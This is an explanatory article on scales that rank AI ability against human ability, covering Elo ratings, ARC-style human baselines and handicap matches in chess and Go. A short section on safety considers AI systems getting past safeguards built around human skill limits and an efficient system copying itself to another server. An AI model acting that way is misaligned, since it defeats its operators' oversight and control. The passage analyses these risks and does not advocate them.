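# Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman and optimal: ranking AI ability against human ability

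## The scale and the quantities behind it

Researchers and journalists often describe what an AI system can do by ranking it against people. They write, for example, that chess programs are superhuman or that a new model has reached human level at reading X-rays. The ranking usually runs from infrahuman (weaker than people) through par-human (about as good) and superhuman (better) to optimal (nothing could do better). People apply these words both to single skills such as chess and to thinking as a whole, and common definitions of superintelligence depend on such rankings.

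The order looks like a ladder with optimal on the top rung, and for chess that picture serves well enough. It fails for tic-tac-toe. A computer can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, yet it cannot beat a ten-year-old who knows the game, because careful play on both sides always leads to a draw. So is the program superhuman? No player could do better, which makes it optimal, but it has no edge over the child. (The child does have to know the game. Siegler and Crowley, in *Constraints on Learning in Nonprivileged Domains*, worked with some nine-year-olds who did not yet use the fork, a move that makes two threats at once.)

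### Domain, score and ceiling

A domain is a class of problems with an agreed way of scoring performance. *Cognitive domain*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives the example of a robotic car. The whole car operates in the domain of driving legally and safely in a city, while its route planner works in the smaller domain of finding an efficient path through a network of streets. A computer can find the best route and check that it is the best, but nobody knows what the best possible city driving would look like.

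Changing the scoring rule can change the ranking even when the task stays the same. If a page of short sums is scored only for correctness, a careful person with a pencil can get full marks, which is the most a computer can get. The computer ranks far higher if speed counts, because it is billions of times faster.

Cost also affects the ranking. The forum post *Superhuman isn't well specified* gives an example from ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find fairly easy. OpenAI's o3, a model from late 2024, scored 87.5%, while online gig workers averaged about 64%. But o3 tried each puzzle 1,024 times, at roughly $3,000 a puzzle, and a person can solve one for about $5. So o3 ranks above the average worker on accuracy but far below on accuracy per dollar.

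With the domain and the scoring rule settled, three numbers do most of the work:

- *a* is the AI's score.
- *h* is the best human's score.
- *c* is the ceiling, the best score that any agent could achieve.

Neither *a* nor *h* can exceed *c*. The headroom, *c* − *h*, is the room for improvement on the best human. A system is superhuman when *a* > *h* and optimal when *a* = *c*. If there is headroom, an optimal system is also superhuman, because *a* = *c* > *h*. If *h* = *c*, there is no headroom and no system can be superhuman. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the best humans already play perfectly, so a perfect program is optimal but not superhuman.

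The ceiling is usually the hardest of these numbers to find. It is easy to find in tic-tac-toe only if we assume that nothing exists beyond the board and the rules. *Logical game*, another Arbital entry, spells out this assumption for chess: the universe contains only the board and two players, and the rules are the laws of physics. In an actual game, a player could bribe the opponent or move the pieces while nobody is looking, so the ceiling would be different. Most practical problems are like the actual game, and any figure for their headroom is a guess. *Rich domain* calls such domains rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that people cannot search them for all the best strategies and cannot easily use their known rules to set firm limits on what someone could achieve.

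### Reference humans

The best human score depends on which humans are chosen for the comparison. *Superhuman isn't well specified* discusses CheXNet, a 2017 program for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, which did better than three of the four radiologists in its study. Fewer than 1% of people are radiologists, so it was also better than about 99% of humanity. CheXNet looks superhuman compared with people in general, but it is infrahuman compared with the best of those four radiologists. With a sample of only four, the best of them may be well below the best radiologist alive.

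Google DeepMind's proposals have used two different reference groups. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rank a system against adults who have the relevant skill, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, prefer a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice makes a large difference because a chess program could outplay 95% of the broad sample, many of whom hardly play, and still lose to most club players.

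Both groups largely use percentiles instead of the single best score. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample on every ability, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Adding people to a sample can raise its maximum but never lower it. A measured *h* is therefore a lower bound on the true *h*, and "better than every human we tested" is a weaker, sometimes much weaker, claim than "better than every human".

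*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) criticizes AI researchers for tending to sample people who are "easy to get", such as graduate students and collaborators. It argues for scales that reflect the spread of ability in whole populations.

The best human score also changes over time and depends on the tools people can use, so a value for *h* needs a date and a list of permitted equipment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that better technology and education make people more capable, which raises the score an AI system has to beat. The report deals with this by tying its definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) to roughly the median performance of today's humans. Burnell and colleagues would give people and AI systems the same access to outside tools. Morris and colleagues suggest that the fair comparison for a self-driving car may be a person driving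 with modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

### The scale on Arbital

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the fullest version of the scale in Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*. This version has eight levels, most with an example from the history of computer chess.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its operators cannot do | Chess in 1966, against a human master |
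| Infrahuman | Clearly weaker, but with some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a human master |
| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Gains nothing from human advice | Chess in about 2016 |
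| Strongly superhuman | Far better than people, or better in ways that shock them | Speed at arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | Performs perfectly | Checkers as of 2007 |

Some of these entries are better supported than others. The date for efficient chess is based on an impression that teams of a human and a computer had begun to lose to computers playing alone, and a note on the page asks readers for a citation. The Go entry is based on human masters' estimates of how far they were from perfect play. They put the distance at one or two stones (units of handicap) before facing Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo, and at three or four afterward.

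The levels rest on different comparisons. Most of the steps from infrahuman to superhuman compare *a* with a human score, and strongly superhuman also depends on the size of the gap. Efficient compares the AI working alone with the same AI plus a human adviser, and optimal compares *a* with *c*. These comparisons need not produce a single order, and Arbital gives two cases where they do not. One is tic-tac-toe. The other is a system that is strongly superhuman without being efficient. It plays far above human masters in a rich domain but has odd weak spots, so masters can still see that some of its moves are wrong.

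Yudkowsky defined the scale relative to an AI's programmers or operators because he wanted it for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. For that purpose, it matters whether the people in charge can foresee what a system will do. The operators of a strictly infrahuman system should not expect any tactic to surprise them. An infrahuman system's tactics might surprise them, but the overall result should not. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* distinguishes these relative thresholds from absolute ones, which do not depend on how clever the operators are. One absolute threshold is whether a system understands that it runs on hardware that someone could switch off.

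But the chess examples do not keep to this reference group. They compare the computer with a master in 1966 and 1986 and with a strong amateur in 1991, and few people who program chess computers are masters. The home computer of 1991 would probably have been infrahuman compared with a master.

### Shorter lists and percentile levels

In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky gives a list of five levels, last updated in June 2016, that drops the operators and compares a machine with humans in general. Arbital also mentions a five-class list from an online encyclopedia that does the same. The two lists differ mainly in the upper half.

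| Level | *Superintelligent* | Encyclopedia list |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Nothing could do better |
| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin | (no such level) |
| Weakly superhuman | Usually beats the best humans, and always beats most humans | (no such level) |
| Superhuman | (no such level) | Better than all humans |
| High-human | (no such level) | Better than most humans |
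| Par-human | About as good as most humans, with strengths and weaknesses | About as good as most humans |
| Infrahuman | Worse than most humans | Worse than most humans |

The same machine can get quite different labels on these lists. The 1986 chess computer was infrahuman compared with a master, but it is high-human on the encyclopedia list because it would have beaten most people, who play chess badly or not at all. The meaning of "superhuman" also varies. On the eight-level scale it means always winning, a stricter standard than "weakly superhuman" on the shorter list. IBM's Deep Blue did not meet the stricter standard in 1997, because it lost a game in its match against the world champion Garry Kasparov, which it won by a single point.

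Morris and colleagues offer a more numerical scale. One level covers systems that match or slightly exceed an unskilled person. The next three start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the top level, "Superhuman", requires a system to outperform 100% of humans. They put Deep Blue and AlphaGo at the 99th-percentile level and the later programs AlphaZero and Stockfish at the top. Yudkowsky rated AlphaGo more highly, seeing the beginnings of strongly superhuman play in the Go of 2017. The Morris scale has no level for optimal performance, and percentiles alone can't define one, because they compare a system with people rather than with the best possible performance. A perfect tic-tac-toe program could never reach the top level, because people can play perfectly too.

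### Measuring the gap with Elo ratings

Phrases like "by a significant margin" call for a unit. Chess has one, the Elo rating, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has rating *R*<sub>A</sub> and player B has rating *R*<sub>B</sub>, A's expected score per game is

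*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400))

Equal ratings give 10^0 = 1 and an expected score of 0.5. If A has 2800 points and B has 2000, the exponent is −800/400 = −2, and 10^−2 is 0.01, so *E* = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, B would be expected to score about one point in total, for example from one win or two draws.

After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between their actual and expected scores. If A only draws with B, A loses about five points under the rules for top players.

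FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describes its rating scale as "arbitrary", meaning that only differences between ratings are informative. FIDE calculates with printed tables, and its *Some comments on the Rating system* calls the formula a "close approximation" to them. The two differ slightly for large leads. The table gives an expected score of 0.99 for leads of 620 to 735 points and 1.0 for anything larger, so our 800-point lead counts as a certain win. FIDE's rules also treat the rating difference as indeterminate after a perfect score and enter a notional 800, because winning every game shows that a player is much stronger than the opposition but not how much stronger.

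*Superhuman isn't well specified* gives chess ratings of 1500 for the average serious player, 2837 for the best living human and about 3700 for the best programs. By the formula, a lead of 863 points gives the program an expected score of about 0.993 against the best human. Deep Blue, at an estimated 2850, would have an expected score of only about 0.52 against the same person, close to an even match. These figures are rough, because a rating is meaningful only within the pool of players who produced it, and today's chess programs mostly play one another.

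Ratings also show how much the choice of reference humans matters. A program rated 1700 would have an expected score of 0.76 against an operator rated 1500 and about 0.001 against the champion.

Elo ratings do not show how close a player is to optimal play. If a perfect tic-tac-toe program and a careful ten-year-old played a thousand rated games, every game would end in a draw, and the two would finish with equal ratings. A reader could not tell from those ratings that both players were already playing optimally.

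## Infrahuman, par-human and high-human

The lower half of the scale has four levels: strictly infrahuman, infrahuman (clearly weaker overall), par-human (about as good) and high-human (as good as exceptionally able people).

On Yudkowsky's version of the scale, the first three levels compare a system with its own operators, but high-human compares it with the most capable people anywhere. Par-human and high-human are therefore nearly the same for a chess program run by grandmasters, but may be far apart for one run by ordinary programmers.

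### Finding moves and scoring points

Infrahuman, par-human and high-human describe how well a system scores. "Strictly infrahuman" adds a condition about which moves the system can find. Let *M* be the set of good moves (or solutions) that the system can find in a domain, and *N* the set that its operators can find. The condition is that *M* lies entirely inside *N*. Even a program that loses nearly every game fails this condition if it can find one good move that its operators can't.

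We can infer little about the score from the condition alone. A spelling checker may find only mistakes that a careful editor could find, but it never gets tired, so it might catch more of them in a long manuscript than the editor would.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) gave the 400 puzzles of the public evaluation set to online workers, about ten people per puzzle. They compared these people with a program built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which generated thousands of candidate solutions as code and submitted the most common answers. With two attempts per puzzle, the program solved 42% and people solved 60% on average, so the program was infrahuman.

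The program was also close to strictly infrahuman compared with the group as a whole. It solved about 168 puzzles, and all but two of these had also been solved by at least one person. With more than ten people per puzzle, someone might have solved those two as well. A single participant would typically have missed two puzzles in five, and so could have found more of the program's answers surprising.

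### Computer chess from 1966 to 1996

Ratings for the earliest chess programs are uncertain. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), AI Impacts found that writers commonly rate the programs of the 1950s and 1960s at 800 to 1200 Elo points, but could not find transparent sources for the figures. A beginner is rated about 800, an average player 1500 and a professional 2200. By the Elo formula, a program rated 1200 would be expected to score about three points in a thousand games against a player rated 2200.

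That fits Yudkowsky's description of computer chess in 1966 as strictly infrahuman compared with a master, although a rating can't show whether a program ever found a move that the master would have missed. Programs could already compete with weaker players. In 1967 Mac Hack, written at MIT, became the first program to win a tournament game against a person.

In 1968 the Scottish chess player David Levy bet that no program would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Northwestern University's Chess 4.7 by 3½ to 1½, but he lost one of the five games. The program was infrahuman compared with Levy, yet it could still win occasionally.

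Yudkowsky's next example is harder to defend. He calls the computer chess of 1986 infrahuman compared with a master, but Belle, a machine built at Bell Labs, had earned the title of US master in 1983. His label fits the programs people could buy for a home computer, or a comparison with a master well above the minimum standard, but not the strongest machines of the time.

Those machines soon reached the high-human range. In 1988 Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game. Kasparov beat Deep Thought 2–0 the next year. In February 1996 he played six games against Deep Blue, losing the first, drawing two and winning three. Deep Blue therefore scored a third of the points, and setting *E* = 1/3 in the Elo formula gives a rating difference of 400 × log<sub>10</sub> 2, or about 120 points in Kasparov's favor. Six games are too few to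 measure the gap precisely, but a machine that close to the world champion was playing as well as exceptionally able people.

### What each level implies for safety

Yudkowsky writes that operators should expect no surprising tactics from a strictly infrahuman system and no surprising overall result from an infrahuman one. With a par-human system, they have to start worrying that people will lose any event decided by competition. He adds that if an AI is competing with its makers at all, something has probably gone wrong already, because a well-designed system should not work against them.

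Par-human ability also matters when no one has planned a contest. Many safeguards work only because most people lack the skill to get past them. A par-human system might get past such a safeguard, perhaps in a way that no person would try.

Operators should assume that a high-human system will probably find any strategy that a person would find. A par-human system could more easily miss one. Suppose an operator relies on a program never thinking of copying itself to another server. This is risky with a par-human system and riskier with a high-human one. Yudkowsky would assume that an efficient system will think of copying itself.

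An AI's infrahuman rating is reassuring about overall results, but less so when a single loss to it would be serious. Under the Elo formula, a system rated 200 points below its operators has a 24% chance of winning a contest that can't end in a draw. If the contests are independent, its chance of winning at least one out of ten is 1 − 0.76^10, or about 94%.

### Two senses of par-human

Yudkowsky describes a par-human system as one that scores close to a person overall, but is better than people at some parts of the domain and worse at others.

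Suppose a domain has two equally weighted parts and a person scores 70 on each. A system that scores 69 and 71 is par-human in the first sense, with no notable strengths or weaknesses. A system that scores 100 and 40 also averages 70, but it is far better than the person at one part and far worse at the other. A system that scores 100 and 10 has the same mix of strengths and weaknesses but averages only 55, so it is infrahuman overall. An operator who knows only the average can't tell which contests a system will lose.

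*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested several models, including OpenAI's o3, on ConceptARC, a set of ARC-style puzzles meant to be easy for people. When the grids were given as text, with a number for each color, o3 solved 77.1% on its first attempt, against 73% for people. When they were given as images, which is how people saw them, its best result was 29.2%, even with programming tools. So o3 looked par-human or slightly better with text and clearly infrahuman with images.

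Beger and colleagues also asked for the rule behind each answer. One puzzle required the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the shapes by size and then by the arbitrary numbers that stood for their colors. That rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. About 27% of o3's correct answers on text were based on unintended or incorrect rules, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct answers.

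With images, o3 had a different weakness. It was worse at applying rules than at identifying them, stating the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but producing the right grid for only 29.2%.

### The dispute over "human-level"

The more common terms "human-level" and "human-equivalent" have the same ambiguity. Yudkowsky advises against "human-equivalent" because it suggests a human balance of abilities, as if an AI that talked about as well as a person would also do arithmetic about as well. Such a system is unlikely, since computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades.

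He also objects to "human-level AI" as a name for artificial general intelligence. Narrow programs reach human level at particular tasks without being general, and a general system could be weaker or stronger than people overall. We may link generality with the human level only because no other animal shows a weaker form of general intelligence. He also complains that discussions of "human-level AI" stall when someone points out that AIs will not have a human balance of abilities.

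The forum post *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* adds that the term can lead people to dismiss capable AIs. They may dismiss an AI that explains jokes well because it can't invent a salsa recipe, even though a system can be dangerous without being good at everything. They may also dismiss an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy well because the best players still beat it, but by that standard no human has human-level intelligence either. The post also warns that people may take the term to imply consciousness, because they believe all humans are conscious.

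Several commenters defended the term as shorthand. One took it to mean the average person. Another suggested it could mean anything between the 10th and 100th percentiles of human ability at the tasks under discussion, and thought it useful for hypothetical systems that are neither obviously below nor obviously above people. The post's author replied that passing the median person does not seem to be a special event, and asked why an AI would become more dangerous at an IQ of 100 than at 95 or 107.

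The defense works best for single tasks. "Human-level at Diplomacy" is informative because the game is fixed and its players are easy to identify. But a band from the 10th to the 100th percentile includes both systems that lose to most players and systems that match the champion. "Human-level AI", without a task, leaves out nearly everything a reader needs to know. Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that even "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort.

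### How human baselines are made

A human baseline is the score people get on a test, used for comparison with AI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a well-educated adult as the reference, in addition to the groups described in the previous section. Baselines can differ greatly even when the people tested are much the same, as with ConceptARC.

For *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell recruited 482 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites for paid online work. They excluded 55 who gave empty or nonsensical explanations and 12 who failed very simple puzzles, which left 415. Usually 8 to 14 people tried each of the 480 test grids, and each person had three guesses per grid. Accuracy ranged from 83% to 97% across 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023)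 reports 91% overall.

The 73% that Beger and colleagues reported two years later came from the same study's unpublished data and counted only first attempts. (They mention only participants from Prolific, so the sample may also have differed.) On that basis o3 did better than people, with 77.1%. It looks infrahuman next to the 91%, but that comparison gives people three guesses and o3 only one.

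The human baseline for the original ARC puzzles has changed too. An early study put human accuracy at 83.8%, but it used only 40 puzzles from the training set, the easier half of the public collection. LeGris and colleagues tested 1,729 people on all 800 public puzzles. Each person received $10 and usually tried five puzzles, with no time limit. After each attempt, they learned whether it was correct.

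| Puzzles | Whose score | Attempts | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptARC | Average participant | 3 | 91% |
| ConceptARC | Average participant | 1 | 73% |
| ARC training set | Average participant | 3 | 76.2% |
| ARC training set | Average participant | 1 | 59.9% |
| ARC evaluation set | Average participant | 3 | 64.2% |
| ARC evaluation set | Average participant | 1 | 47.8% |
| ARC evaluation set | Anyone in the group | 3 | 98.8% |

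The human score on the same 400 evaluation puzzles could therefore be anywhere from 47.8%, for the average participant, to 98.8%, for the group as a whole. A system that solved 70% would be better than the average participant and far worse than the group. We can't determine *h*, the score of the best single person, from this study, because about a third of the participants solved every evaluation puzzle they tried, and five puzzles each are too few to tell which of them was best.

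The human average is also uncertain because some participants gave up. In the evaluation group, 242 of 946 participants left incomplete data. LeGris and colleagues estimated that the average of 64.2% would have been 55.9% if the dropouts had failed all their remaining puzzles, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. They considered both extremes unrealistic.

Writers often compare the 64% figure with o3's 87.5%, as described in the previous section. The two scores come from different puzzles, since o3 took a separate test of 100 puzzles that the organizers had not made public.

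A model may also have seen old puzzles in training. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates new puzzles on ConceptARC's 16 concepts and checked 1,600 of them by hand. Models with downloadable weights scored up to 86.67% on the original puzzles but no more than 63.48% on the new ones. The models may have been familiar with the original puzzles, or the new ones could be harder. Testing the same people on both sets would help separate these explanations.

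The new puzzles also showed more uneven ability. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved about 83% of the tests on "center" and 33% of those on "count". In the original study, people who were allowed three guesses had scored 94% and 88% on those concepts.

Most published baselines come with much less detail than these. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 papers that introduced tests of image understanding. Only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, only one stated a time limit for the participants, and only one stated the screen resolution. Without this information, readers can't tell whether participants had ten seconds or ten minutes, or whether they could see the fine detail in an image.

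Researchers have begun to propose remedies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, asks AI developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and how much time they had for the test. It also asks them to report any important differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human comparison. Burnell and colleagues go further and recommend private test questions and an independent audit of the results. They want separate scores for ten faculties, including memory, attention and social cognition, because a single average would hide a serious weakness in one of them. They concede that several of the ten still lack good tests.

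### Percentile bands in "Levels of AGI"

Morris and colleagues call their percentile scale Levels of AGI. The "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" (formerly "Virtuoso") levels start at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, and the level below them is "Emerging". Competent corresponds roughly to par-human, and Expert and Exceptional to high-human.

A second dimension separates narrow systems from general ones. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, for example, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging overall. They do not give an exact share of tasks for "most", but they expect it to be very high, though probably below 100%, since no person is good at everything either.

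The levels describe what a system can do under good conditions, which may be more than its users get from it. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. They say it may be only Competent in practice, because most users find it hard to write the instructions needed to get its best images.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the split between narrow and general treats generality as something a system either has or lacks. Their *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) instead grades generality in several levels, by how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Zhang, Qi and Zhou (2024), in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion*, make a smaller change, adding a "Broad" column between narrow and general. Kasirzadeh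 and Gabriel's criticism seems right, because a system that handles half of all office work fits neither description well. But finer grades still depend on a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues leave that list open.

Percentiles also show how a system ranks against people, but not how far apart the scores are. If most people score between 70 and 75 on a test, one extra point can move a system ahead of a large part of the population. On a test where scores are spread out, the same rise in percentile might take years of progress.

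### How long AI takes to cross the human range

The shorter the distance between a beginner and a champion, the less warning people may get before a par-human system overtakes the best humans. AI Impacts, a research project on the progress of AI, estimated this distance in years for chess, Go, English draughts (checkers) and image classification on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs.

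| Task | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the highest human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Superhuman, 2017 | More than 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Close to the world champion, 1994 | About 38 |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |

In the three board games, AI took decades to get from beginner to champion, but the dates are uncertain. The start date for chess comes from an unsourced graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 points in about 1950, which would make the period longer. AI Impacts counts the draughts program Chinook as superhuman from 1994, when it drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness, but those draws are better evidence that Chinook was par-human compared with Tinsley.

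The ImageNet figure covers only part of the human range, from an untrained person to a trained one, so it doesn't show that the whole range is narrow in image classification. For some other tasks, nobody can work out the lower part of the range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a follow-up to the AI Impacts project, found programs that people had tested only against experts.

The number of years AI takes to move from one level of ability to another also depends on money, hardware and how many people are working on the problem, so it doesn't measure distance alone. Progress within a single game can be uneven. By 2011 the Go program Zen had reached the amateur rank of 5 dan, ahead of most hobbyists. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Go programs therefore went from strong amateur to champion in about five years, a small part of the total time they took to reach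 that level. Progress in chess looks steadier. Chess programs gained about 2,100 Elo points between 1957 and 2006, an average of 43 a year, and AI Impacts' figures imply a similar pace from then until 2020.

Language models have crossed part of the range on ConceptARC much faster. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 25% of the puzzles, while people solved 91% under the same rule of three guesses. By 2025, o3 had passed people's first-attempt score, at least when the puzzles were given as text. In about two years, models had moved only from well below the average participant to slightly above. The average participant is a much lower bar than a world champion, the endpoint AI Impacts used for chess.

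## Weakly and strongly superhuman

A system moves from high-human to superhuman when it outscores the best person, but writers disagree about how reliably it has to do so. The eight-level scale on Arbital requires it to win every time. Yudkowsky's shorter list requires a weakly superhuman system to beat the best humans only most of the time, and a strongly superhuman one to beat everyone by a significant margin.

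### Deep Blue and its successors

Deep Blue's one loss to Kasparov in 1997 rules it out under the stricter wording. Whether it qualifies under the weaker one depends on what "better most of the time" means in a game with draws. Deep Blue won two games and drew three, according to the essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, so it won only a third of the games but scored 3½ points out of 6, which is more than half.

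By the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(3.5/2.5), or about 58 points. The score is weak evidence for even this lead, because three of the six games had a winner and three wins can't split evenly. One side had to finish at least a point ahead even if the two were equally strong.

Deep Blue does better on the other half of Yudkowsky's definition, which requires beating most humans all of the time. With an estimated rating of 2850, it would concede about 4 points in 10,000 games to an average serious player rated 1500.

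Arbital uses "superhuman" inconsistently. Arbital's *Deep Blue* describes the machine as the first to play superhuman chess relative to the best human of its time, but the scale on the same wiki uses computer chess in 2006 as its example of always winning. The *Deep Blue* entry seems to use something closer to the weaker wording.

AlphaGo raises the same problem. It beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) covered the game he won. A year later an AI beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0. That result doesn't show that the AI would always win, because a player has a one in eight chance of winning three straight games against an equal.

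Today's chess programs easily meet the weaker standard. The best program's expected score against the best human is 0.993, which falls just short of the "always" in the stricter standard, but the Elo formula never gives exactly 1, however large the rating lead. A practical version of the stricter standard would set a threshold, such as 99% of the points. Today's programs meet that threshold, while Deep Blue, which scored 58%, fell far short.

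### The margin in rating points

"Strongly superhuman" also needs a threshold, and the choice of unit matters more. In rating points, the best chess program leads the best human by 863, about two-thirds of the 1,337 points by which the best human leads the average serious tournament player.

Large leads are hard to measure directly. A program 400 points stronger still would concede about 0.7 points in a thousand games instead of 7, and no champion is going to play the thousands of games needed to tell the two apart. (Frequent draws among very strong players can also hide differences in skill.)

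### Piece odds in chess

A handicap gets around this problem. The stronger side starts at a disadvantage, and the organizers increase it until the match is close.

In chess handicap games, the stronger side usually starts without one of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero, a free program built around a neural network, has versions that start without a knight, a rook or the queen. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes the early matches. In March 2024, Leela played without a knight against the grandmaster David Navara, who won six games, lost two and drew two. That December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, played Leela at the same handicap and won only one game, losing six and drawing seven. By then the developers had trained a network specifically to play a piece down. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that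 the new network also beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman in an unofficial match, with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses.

Stronger players did no better in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, won one of 16 games with an extra knight, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the programs on his home computers. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games, without a win. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Nakamura then played with an extra rook, expecting the bigger handicap to make more of a difference, but lost that match too.

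Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) adds results at rook odds for blitz and slow ("classical") games. In the table, the first number under "time" is each player's minutes for the game and the second is the extra seconds per move. In the classical games, Leela still moved at blitz speed.

| Piece missing | Human side | Time | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
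| Knight | Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 13, 2, 1 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 + 2 | 7, 5, 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 + 2 | 39, 11, 9 |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 + 30 | 18, 8, 5 |

The last two rows show how much thinking time matters. Without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but 2321 in classical games. Kaufman estimates that in a classical match, Leela would be even with a player rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook, and with a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 when it starts without a knight. So a program missing a knight is still superhuman in blitz, but only high-human in classical games, where people have more time to think.

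Another version of Leela gives up its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is above 2700, won the prize with an overall score of 20–14.

### Stones in Go

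In Go, the weaker player starts with extra stones on the board as a handicap. This handicap can be adjusted in finer steps than the chess handicap of removing pieces.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. He received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points at the start according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报. He had five hours per game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute moves during his turns.

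Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4½ points. He won the third by 11½, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*. If KataGo started each game 17 points behind, as estimated, it made up about 12 points in the second game and 5 or 6 in the third.

PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the two-stone handicap. The result gives a rough measure of the gap between human and program, but it doesn't overturn a decade of evidence, as a win without the stones would have. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) treats it as settled that people can no longer compete with the top programs on even terms, and describes the stones and extra time as an attempt to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

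Faster games appear to widen the gap, as they do in chess. In April 2026 professionals played an AI with five minutes each, plus three periods of 30 seconds. *Code Name*, a forum thread about the event, gives a provisional tally (xela, 2026). The professional lost on time with three handicap stones and won with four. With five stones, the professionals won one game of three, and with six they won both. The sample is tiny, and it would be odd if five stones really helped less than four.

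### Speed

Computers beat humans by far larger margins in calculation speed than in any board game. According to *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, the processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime. A lifetime of 70 years is about 2.2 billion seconds, so the phone is more than two billion times as fast. A person would need weeks to multiply one pair and would almost certainly make mistakes.

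The essay contrasts this with chess, where programs easily beat the best players but can't do a human lifetime's work in a second. It explains the difference by arguing that human brains are fairly good at recognizing complex patterns, which chess partly depends on, but very bad at carrying out the millions of trivial steps that make up long multiplication.

### Whether experts can see why the AI wins

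Arbital also counts an AI as strongly superhuman if people don't understand key principles of the domain and so are shocked at how it wins. A novice playing Go against a grandmaster is in the same position.

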